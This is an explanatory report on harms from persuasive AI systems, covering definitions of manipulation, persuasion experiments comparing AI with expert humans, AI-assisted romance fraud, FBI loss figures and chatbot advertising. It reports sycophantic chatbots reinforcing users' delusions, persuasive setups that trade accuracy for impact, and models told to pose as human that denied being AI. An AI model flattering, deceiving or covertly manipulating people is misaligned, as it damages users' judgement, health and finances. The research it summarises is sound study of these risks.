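# Harms from persuasive AI systems and why they are hard to predict

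## What counts as persuasion, manipulation and harm when the speaker is an AI?

AI persuasion is the influence of an AI system on what people believe, prefer or do. The system is usually a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write fluently and converse on almost any subject. Some developers sell models specifically to write persuasive copy. Others build assistants, tutors, health coaches and companion apps, which can change a user's mind without anyone having planned it. This influence can help people, for instance by getting them to exercise more, but it can also harm their finances, health, relationships or judgement.

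Tom Millar, a 53-year-old former prison officer in Sudbury, Canada, began using ChatGPT in 2024 to write letters for a compensation case over post-traumatic stress disorder. In April 2025 he asked it about the speed of light. He told Agence France-Presse, in an interview carried by Daily Sabah, that it replied, "Nobody's ever thought of things this way." Within weeks, with the chatbot's help and praise, he had sent dozens of physics papers to journals. He talked to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day, spent his savings on things like a $10,000 telescope, and applied to be pope. He twice ended up in a psychiatric ward against his will, and his wife left him that September. This is one man's account, and we can't know what would have happened without the chatbot. But his description of the praise is credible, because OpenAI released an update that same April and withdrew it within weeks for flattering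 users too much.

### Forms of influence

Whether ChatGPT persuaded Millar, manipulated him or did something else depends partly on definitions. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) proposed definitions that later experiments at Google DeepMind, where many of the team work, have built on. It divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion presents someone with an "irresistible" incentive, such as an imminent physical threat. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances for the exploiter's gain. Persuasion shapes a belief or action in a way that the person could, at least in theory, resist.

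The team set coercion and exploitation aside because in 2024 the capacity of AI systems for either was still "largely hypothetical", whereas researchers had already documented persuasion. The boundaries between these categories are somewhat imprecise. For example, the team classifies a chatbot's threat to end the conversation unless the user complies as manipulation rather than coercion, presumably because the user can ignore the threat.

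Some scholars call every kind of influence persuasion, including force, while others use the word only for appeals to reason. El-Sayed and colleagues take a middle position, using it for rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two.

Their definitions of rational persuasion and manipulation apply to the messages a model produces. Both require that a message be likely to convince users to "shape, reinforce, or change" what they do, believe or prefer. Rational persuasion does this by providing "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". Manipulation does it by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as giving a loss more weight than an equal gain, and a cognitive bias is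 the predictable error that comes from relying on such shortcuts.

The opening clause requires only that a message be "likely" to convince, so a message can be manipulative even if it fails or nobody intended it to manipulate. The word "reinforce" means that conversations where the user supplied the idea also count. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who became manic over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. He was convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. Østergaard, a psychiatrist, writes that ChatGPT "consistently consolidated" these beliefs. A single case report cannot establish how often this happens or whether the man would have fallen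 ill anyway, but this case is a clear instance of reinforcement.

Under the condition about decision-making, a message that relies on a mental shortcut isn't manipulative if it doesn't make the person's choice any worse. Rational persuasion also has to suit its audience. El-Sayed and colleagues say in a note that a sound argument in unintelligible jargon, or in a language the user does not speak, is closer to disguised manipulation. They treat deception, which instills false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation, since a message can also manipulate people by playing on their emotions without saying anything false.

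The reply to Millar looks manipulative by these definitions. It was flattering, almost certainly untrue, and likely to strengthen a belief he was starting to form. It is harder to judge from one line of a months-long conversation whether the reply was also likely to degrade his decision-making.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation in stronger terms, as *deliberately* circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to do this deliberately, but their measurements do not depend on the answer. The researchers count manipulative cues, which are identifiable tactics in the model's messages, such as an appeal to guilt.

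### Process harm and outcome harm

An AI can harm a person through the way it influences them or through what they believe or do as a result. El-Sayed and colleagues call the first process harm and the second outcome harm.

Process harm comes from the manipulative elements of persuasion, so rational persuasion causes none. This account follows the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who distinguishes influence that bypasses reason by working outside the person's awareness from influence that counters reason by stirring up emotions or desires the person is aware of but would not act on after reflection. Both kinds damage the person's autonomy, regardless of how the decision turns out.

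Both kinds of persuasion can cause outcome harm. Someone might use good reasons to persuade a parent to give a child a nutritious meal, when neither of them can know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The child falls ill even though both people reasoned well from what they knew. El-Sayed and colleagues also give an example in which an AI system makes a sound case for a healthier diet and the user gradually develops an eating disorder. Checking that a model argues honestly therefore does not guarantee a good result, and outcomes also vary with the person and the setting.

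Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, but that it causes outcome harm only if it changes the person's belief or behaviour in a way that goes against their own interests. The claim about process harm is easy to accept when a guilt trip works, but harder when it has no effect on the target. The philosophical backing for their view is that manipulation is a *pro tanto* wrong, something that counts against an act in itself although other considerations can outweigh it. This supports calling a failed attempt wrong, but calling it harmful requires a further claim, which people who think of harm as a setback to someone's life will not want to accept.

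El-Sayed and colleagues also sort harms into eight categories, based on the part of life they affect. Each is shown here with one of their examples.

| Harm | What it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Access to money and resources | A mental health chatbot persuades an anxious user to avoid public places, and the user ends up quitting their job |
| Physical | Bodily integrity or life | A model talks a user into following its incorrect treatment plan in place of effective care |
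| Environmental | Living things, climate and pollution | A model persuades farmers to use an unsafe pesticide |
| Psychological | Mental and emotional well-being | A chatbot keeps agreeing that nobody understands the user, who then does not seek professional help |
| Sociocultural | Social ties and cohesion | A romantic companion app convinces a user that nobody else cares for them as much |
| Political | Political choices, debate and institutions | A voting-advice chatbot steers a user to a candidate who campaigned against one of the user's core values |
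| Privacy | Legal or moral rights to privacy | A model gets a user to reveal passwords or the answers to security questions |
| Autonomy | The ability to make one's own informed choices | A user leans on a model for decisions about jobs and partners and gradually loses the habit of thinking them through |

One event often falls under several headings. Millar lost his savings, his mental health and his marriage, so his case involves economic, psychological and sociocultural harm, and arguably harm to autonomy as well. Autonomy fits the list a little awkwardly, because damage to it also defines process harm. In the table's example, a person's ability to make decisions declines slowly over many conversations, each of which might look harmless. Environmental harm is so far hypothetical. El-Sayed and colleagues illustrate it with two invented scenarios and cite no incident.

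### Why AI changes the risk

Advertisers, preachers and swindlers persuaded people long before chatbots existed, but El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that generative AI has a new risk profile.

A chatbot can adjust to the user during a conversation. Someone writing a leaflet has to guess what readers will object to, but a chatbot receives each objection and can try another approach in its next message.

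Conversations can also run long, and current models can take a lot of earlier text into account, so a belief can shift in steps too small to notice. Micky Small, a 53-year-old Californian, said in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026) that she did not at first believe ChatGPT when it told her she was 42,000 years old and had lived many lifetimes. The chatbot insisted, and she recalled that its repetition of certain points gradually made her feel that "maybe this could be true." Small already believed in past lives, which probably made the idea easier to accept, though she says she never asked for role play.

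A call centre supervisor can listen in on sales staff, but no human reviews most chatbot conversations because there are far too many of them. El-Sayed and colleagues conclude that rules for AI persuasion should be precautionary.

A patient con artist also adapts to the victim and moves in small steps, but AI can do this with enormous numbers of people at once and with nobody watching. This argument is based on how the technology works, and experiments test some parts of it better than others. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, participants who talked to the model had to exchange at least five turns with it. That is enough for the model to adjust to them, but it tells us little about someone who talks to it for 16 hours a day.

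### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can manipulate someone who sees what is going on. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence a person's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They count influence as covert when the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. This definition fits the ordinary picture of the manipulator as a puppeteer, and it clearly separates manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open.

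Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden. In one of his counterexamples, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father does not want his daughter to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels out of guilt. Nothing about this is hidden, yet it seems plainly manipulative. In another counterexample, a marketing expert who understands targeted advertising well keeps seeing advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30, and begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

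Klenk's other argument, which does not rely on intuitions about cases, is that requiring manipulation to be hidden puts the responsibility in the wrong place. Under that requirement, influence stops being manipulation once the target sees through it, so whether a car salesman is manipulating a customer depends on how alert the customer is. Victims would share the blame for not noticing, and governments would have an excuse to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators. Defenders of the requirement could say instead that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence, which does not depend on the target's alertness, but Klenk points out that Susser and colleagues explicitly reject that version. It would not help with the father either, since he hides nothing.

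Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and chooses a method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons that person may have for doing so. In a later essay, *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" because the earlier word suggested that manipulators are lazy. On this account, a company that tuned a chatbot purely to keep people talking would be manipulating them even if it disclosed this at the top of every chat. The category is very broad and includes parents who get small children to bed without giving reasons, but Klenk accepts this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong.

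When the test of hiddenness is applied to AI, it is unclear what has to be hidden. If it is the fact that a machine wrote the text, then all unlabelled AI writing is manipulative. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) concludes that the test risks including too many cases while also missing some important ones. Hiddenness is also hard to measure. Researchers could ask people whether they noticed a system influencing them, but *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that the question itself may prompt them to answer yes.

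El-Sayed and colleagues, who include Susser, quote the 2019 definition and mention Klenk's objection in a footnote, but leave covertness out of their own definition. This seems the right choice for research on chatbots, because flattery and guilt can work on people who recognise them, and a definition that depends on the user's awareness would be very hard to apply to a transcript.

### Can the line hold in practice?

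El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation, though important in theory, is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for the benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. Emotion makes the distinction harder to draw because it is often part of good reasoning. Fear of a dangerous illness is a sensible response to the facts, so a message that frightens someone is not manipulative for that reason alone. Some influences fit no category well. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* gives the example of a mental health assistant that appeals to social stereotypes to influence its patients. This is neither coercion nor an appeal to reason, but it is not necessarily manipulation, because other kinds of influence also fall between those two.

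Akbulut and colleagues look for manipulative cues within a conversation, so they do not have to classify the whole conversation as persuasion or manipulation. They call the frequency of these cues the model's propensity and use it as a stand-in for process harm. They separately measure efficacy, which is how far people change their beliefs or behaviour, as a stand-in for outcome harm. They deliberately call this *persuasive* efficacy, because a participant who changes their mind may have responded to the good arguments, the manipulative cues or both. Persuasion and manipulation are therefore much easier to tell apart in a model's messages than in the effects those messages have on a person.

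People often want AI to persuade them. They sign up for coaching, weight-loss programmes and courses because they expect to need a push. But agreeing to a goal does not mean agreeing to every method. A client who wants to get fit may not want to be shamed into it. Wanting the influence does not protect people from harm either. When OpenAI moved users to a less flattering model, Millar found a way to go back to the old one.

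### How to read the experiments

Most of the firmer evidence on AI persuasion comes from randomised experiments. Researchers randomly assign participants either to talk to a model or to join a control group that does not. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them that is too large to be chance is an effect of the conversation. The size of that difference also depends on what the control group does instead. In the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants, the control group read information cards that also favoured one side. The comparison therefore measures what a conversation with a model adds to one-sided reading, which is less than the conversation's whole effect.

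Many studies ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the experiment. Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 58 among those who talked to the model and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The model's effect is then 6 percentage points. That average could mean that everyone moved by 6 points, or that one person in ten moved by 60 and the rest didn't move.

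For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone donates money, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds are the number of people who did the thing divided by the number who did not. If 60 of 300 people in the control group donate, the odds are 60/240, or 0.25. If 100 of 300 donate after talking to the model, the odds are 100/200, or 0.5, and the odds ratio is 0.5/0.25 = 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. In this example, the share of donors rose from 20% to 33%, an increase of two thirds, so an odds ratio of 2 does not mean that people became twice as likely to donate. For rare events, it does mean roughly that, but the absolute change can be tiny, such as from one person in 10,000 to two. An odds ratio therefore means little without the base rate, which here is the share of people in the control group to whom the event happens.

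## How persuasive is conversational AI, and what makes it so?

By 2026 the best AI models were better than champion debaters at changing people's minds in written conversation. Psychologists have proposed many ways a machine might persuade people, and experiments support some of them much better than others.

### Six proposed mechanisms

El-Sayed and colleagues list six mechanisms of AI persuasion, meaning psychological processes, and match each to the model features that trigger it. They built the list from a literature review and workshops with academics. Much of the underlying research was on human persuasion or robots, so for chatbots the list is best read as a set of hypotheses.

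People agree more readily with someone they like. A model can build *trust and rapport* through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the truth. El-Sayed and colleagues cite work in which larger models were more sycophantic than smaller ones and agreed with wrong answers even in arithmetic. Sycophancy comes partly from training on human feedback, which teaches a model to produce the kinds of answers people prefer. A sycophantic model can persuade users without introducing any new ideas, as when a model praised Tom Millar for his physics.

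*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human traits to something that isn't human. A chatbot encourages this just by writing "I" and "me", which suggest a mind with inner states. *Personalisation* means fitting the message to the recipient. A model that retains what users tell it might stop mentioning evidence that humans cause climate change to a user who doubts it. *Deception* can involve false authority, when a model states nonsense in the tone of an expert. *Manipulative strategies* include guilt, threats and fearmongering, such as presenting isolated incidents as a trend. A model can also *alter the choice environment*, the way a person's options are presented, by quoting a treatment's survival rate instead of its death rate or by leaving out inconvenient facts.

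El-Sayed and colleagues rank these mechanisms by their risk of process harm, from deception and manipulative strategies at the top to personalisation at the bottom. They place personalisation last because fitting a sound argument to the listener leaves their reasoning intact, though it can make other tactics work better. An anxious person, for example, is easier to frighten. The researchers admit that the order is "not an exact science", and it does not show which mechanisms persuade best. The list also omits giving people a lot of facts, which turned out to matter most for changing opinions.

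### AI against human persuaders

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, which is negligible and well within the range of chance. But about three quarters of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies, so AI did better than humans in some settings and worse in others.

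Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies until May 2025, and much of what they found was already old. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. When they analysed format, topic and model together, conversations did better than single messages, but GPT-3 also did better than GPT-4. They estimated five effects from twelve data points, so neither result is strong evidence.

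Newer models in live conversation did far better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal before and after a text chat with a partner who might be a human or an AI. These chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

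The researchers sought out good human opponents. They picked the "selected laypeople" through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the issues, and the best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
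|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | About 3 hours of live practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week ahead, plus about 10,000 conversations in a typical career | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | Two more 4-hour sessions | 9.7 | 4.1 |

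No individual human did better than the AI average either. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI.

The coaching let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. (The coached debaters' gap of 4.1 comes from the second experiment alone. The equivalent figure before coaching was 6.0.)

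Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

Participants rated the slowed-down AI as more human than the unrestricted version, by 7.5 points out of 100, yet it persuaded them less, so seeming human can't explain much of the AI's advantage in these conversations. Rapport probably can't either. When the AI was slowed down, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much participants had learned fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as ratings of how well it understood them. Seeming human and rapport may both matter more in a companion app that someone has used for months.

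### Why dense information works

At full speed the AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Conversation length and speed changed along with the number of claims, so this is strong circumstantial evidence, though not quite proof, that the number of claims explains the AI's advantage.

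An earlier and larger set of experiments had similar results. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models talk to more than 76,000 British adults about 707 political issues. They gave each model one of eight instructions at random. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners favour did worse than this basic instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

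A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Model size mattered less than many people had feared, since a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. Post-training, the tuning developers do after a model has learned to predict text, could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

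As part of their own post-training, the researchers also trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change the user's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited resources could build highly persuasive systems. That may be right, but the reward model was itself a tuned version of GPT-4o and had learned from 56,283 conversations, so the whole system required more resources than the small chatbot alone.

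These changes of opinion fade, but some outlast the conversation. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Five to ten months after the contest with human experts, the researchers followed up with participants and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

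### What persuasion costs in accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, the team also used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims. The system, whose ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings, rated 81% of them accurate. But the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

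This doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. AISI's *How do AI models persuade* suggests that a model trying to make many claims runs out of reliable facts and uses weaker material. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it did not become more persuasive. However, that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary request for facts, so it was a weak test of whether fabrication increases persuasion.

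The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is not inevitable. Another of the team's training methods, which trained a model to imitate successful conversations, improved accuracy by about 5 points and left persuasiveness unchanged. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

### The dispute over personalisation

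A common fear is that AI will persuade people by tailoring its arguments to each person's psychology. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) gives this some support. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, messages that ChatGPT wrote to suit a reader's personality, political ideology or moral values influenced readers more than messages that weren't personalised. The topics ranged from consumer products to climate change, and one short prompt naming the trait was enough to produce a tailored message.

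Hackenburg and colleagues found a far smaller effect of personalisation in their 2025 experiments. They tried three methods. The simplest told the model the participant's initial opinion and the reasons they gave for it, and the other two also trained models on nine further details, such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues tested both personalised messages and interactive chats in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), neither changed attitudes more than one generic message did. The result for chats conflicts with the large advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversation. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports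 that Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found personality-matched political advertisements more persuasive, but that the effects were small.

A review, *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, sorts studies of personalized persuasion by the personal data they use, how complex the tailoring is and how the message reaches people. Matz's team and Hackenburg's differ on all three. The kind of data might explain why their results differ, since Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion* suggests that demographic facts may be too broad to help much, while values and personality traits are more precise. But Hackenburg's models also had the participants' own reasons for their opinions, which seem at least as relevant as values or personality traits.

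How the message is delivered seems a better explanation. People in a conversation state their objections, so a model can adapt to them without a profile, whereas the writer of a single message has only the profile to work from. This would explain why a profile added so little in Hackenburg's chats, but not why Argyle's personalised messages failed.

The two sides may also have measured different things. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) describes Matz's work as showing that people perceive personalised content as more persuasive, which doesn't establish that the content changed their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional style changed how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on how much they donated.

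The seven sub-studies by Matz and colleagues were also small, averaging about 255 participants each. Studies of this size can reliably detect only fairly large effects, and they tend to overestimate the effects they do detect.

Tailoring can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* tested donation appeals in two studies. Personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one of them, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worst in both. Tailoring could therefore lose much of its benefit if a model often misidentifies its readers.

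For political opinions, the larger experiments deserve more weight, and personalisation probably makes AI slightly more persuasive on average. But none of those experiments gave a model access to months of someone's private conversations, which an assistant with a long memory could draw on.

### From opinions to actions

Moving a slider on a survey commits people to nothing, so opinion studies don't show whether AI can get them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), again working with AISI, tested this on 14,779 British adults in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Models tried to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. To count as having signed, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive emails from the organisation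 behind the petition.

Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. These effects are as large as those in many studies of face-to-face canvassing, and often larger. But the researchers paid participants, and it may be hard to get the same attention in a real campaign.

The second of these experiments compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue, which had worked best for changing opinions, was the least effective way to get signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly specific commitments added 20.6. A model free to mix all the techniques added 23.7.

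The team found no correlation between how much a set-up changed opinions and how many signatures it produced, but with only 15 set-ups in one experiment and eight in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate one. Another result suggests that the two effects are different. Opinions shifted mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A model may therefore be able to get people to act without changing their minds.

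An AI also outperformed professional fundraisers. In the fourth experiment of the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

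The researchers had told the model to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Information can therefore lead people to act, at least when it describes what acting would achieve. Typing may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since they do much of their work by speaking. It is also easy to give away a pound received minutes ago. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

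### Being persuasive and doing harm

These experiments measured how well the models persuaded people and did not check whether anyone ended up worse off. Signing a petition against child poverty harms nobody, and neither does revising an opinion after hearing good evidence. The changes of opinion don't look much like process harm either, because they came mostly from conversations full of claims, and the models could persuade people without the deception and manipulative strategies that El-Sayed and colleagues consider most dangerous.

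That is only partly reassuring, because rational persuasion needs trustworthy information and the most persuasive set-ups were also among the least accurate. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with human experts, whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

It is also unclear why making more claims persuades people. They may weigh each claim and add up the results, which is roughly how reasoning should work. Or they may use a mental shortcut and treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A model that relied on this shortcut could be manipulative by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition even if every claim were true. The data from the contest fit either explanation. The AI's long, rapid messages may also have left people less time to think of counterarguments.

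The petition results are harder to attribute to good reasons. One strategy led people to imagine how they would feel if they failed to act, and another relied on their wish to be consistent with what they had just said. Both won more signatures than presenting facts about the issue did. Hackenburg and colleagues also told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone, so the influence was covert, as Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires.

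## How can AI persuasion cost people money?

AI persuasion can cost people money in four main ways. Criminals can use a model to win a victim's trust before stealing from them. Companies can pay to have a chatbot steer users towards their products. A model with no hidden purpose can still give bad financial advice in a confident tone. Conversations that aren't about money can also lead a person to change how they live in ways that reduce their income.

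Evidence on how AI persuasion costs people money comes from fraud statistics and experiments, which are hard to combine. Fraud statistics record real losses but can't show how much of the loss AI persuasion caused. Experiments can isolate the effect of a conversation, but participants have at most a few dollars at stake.

### Fraud run with AI

In romance-baiting fraud, the scammer makes contact through a "wrong number" text or a dating profile, drops anyone who seems poor or sceptical, and sends the rest friendly messages every day for weeks or months. The scammer then introduces the victim to a fake investment platform, which displays invented profits and often pays out a small withdrawal to look genuine. The scammer keeps pressing the victim to invest more until the victim runs out of money or gives up. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

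Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of human trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built their trust, largely through scripted text chat. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Forced labour still cost less than paying for the models, and the bosses let only senior staff handle the final step of taking victims' money.

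The researchers also tested whether an AI could build trust on its own. They told 22 participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. For a week, each participant spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each of two partners, without knowing that one of them was an AI. Both partners followed agendas adapted from scam playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also trusted the AI more, by a margin that would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such studies.

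The size of the AI's advantage is very uncertain because the experiment had so few participants. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and real scammers have far more practice. The two partners also recommended different apps, which may explain part of the gap, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The experiment does show that an AI can keep up a false friendship with unsuspecting people for a week. Asking whether their partner was an AI would not have protected them. In a separate test, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were told to pose as human denied being an AI every time.

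### What the official figures count

The FBI's annual report on internet crime first gave a figure for AI-related fraud in its 2025 edition. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, the bureau received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that victims of all internet crime reported losing. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, as iTnews reported in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Reported losses from all investment scams, with or without AI, were $8.6 billion.

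These are losses that victims reported in complaints that mention AI somewhere, so they don't measure what people lost because an AI persuaded them. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* lists the uses of AI the FBI has in mind, including cloned voices, forged identity documents and fake videos of public figures or relatives. Many of these deceive people without a chatbot conversation.

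The FBI says the figure may be too low. If a romance scammer used ChatGPT to polish messages, the victim would usually have no reason to mention AI. Many victims never report anything, as AARP, an American organisation for older people, also points out. People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion in 2025, including losses that didn't involve AI.

*FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (SecureWorld, 2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right for losses from fraud that involved AI at some point. The losses that AI *caused* could be lower than $893 million, because some of these swindles would have worked without it.

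The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $929 million in losses under "confidence/romance" for 2025, whether or not AI played a part. But romance-baiting scams end in a fake investment, so some of their victims are probably counted in the much larger investment category instead.

### Advertising in chatbots

A company can place an advertisement next to a chatbot's answer, or it can influence the answer itself. The big chatbot companies say they sell only advertisements placed next to answers.

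OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. According to its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see a labelled ad below an answer. The system chooses the ad based on the current conversation and, if the user has personalisation switched on, past chats. OpenAI says that advertisers cannot alter ChatGPT's answers and that it keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, mental health and politics. Financial firms may advertise if they meet its eligibility criteria. Users can avoid ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages.

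OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, describes an auction that takes into account both the bid and the advertisement's relevance. Advertisers pay for views or clicks, and the guide suggests starting with a bid of $3 to $5 per click. They can also set the system to optimise for "conversions", such as purchases. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that a language model helps to pick the advertisement by inferring what the user wants from several turns of conversation.

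ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. By the end of August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October it covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

Google sells labelled advertisements in AI Mode, its conversational search service. Sood (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that Google announced in October that it would expand them to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. Google has also tested a format that looks like an ordinary AI Mode answer with the word "Sponsored" above it, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*. It is preparing to bring advertisements to its Gemini app as well, according to Adegbola (2026)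 in *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app*. Anthropic, by contrast, promises in *Claude is a space to think* that its chatbot Claude will remain free of advertisements.

### When the chatbot does the selling

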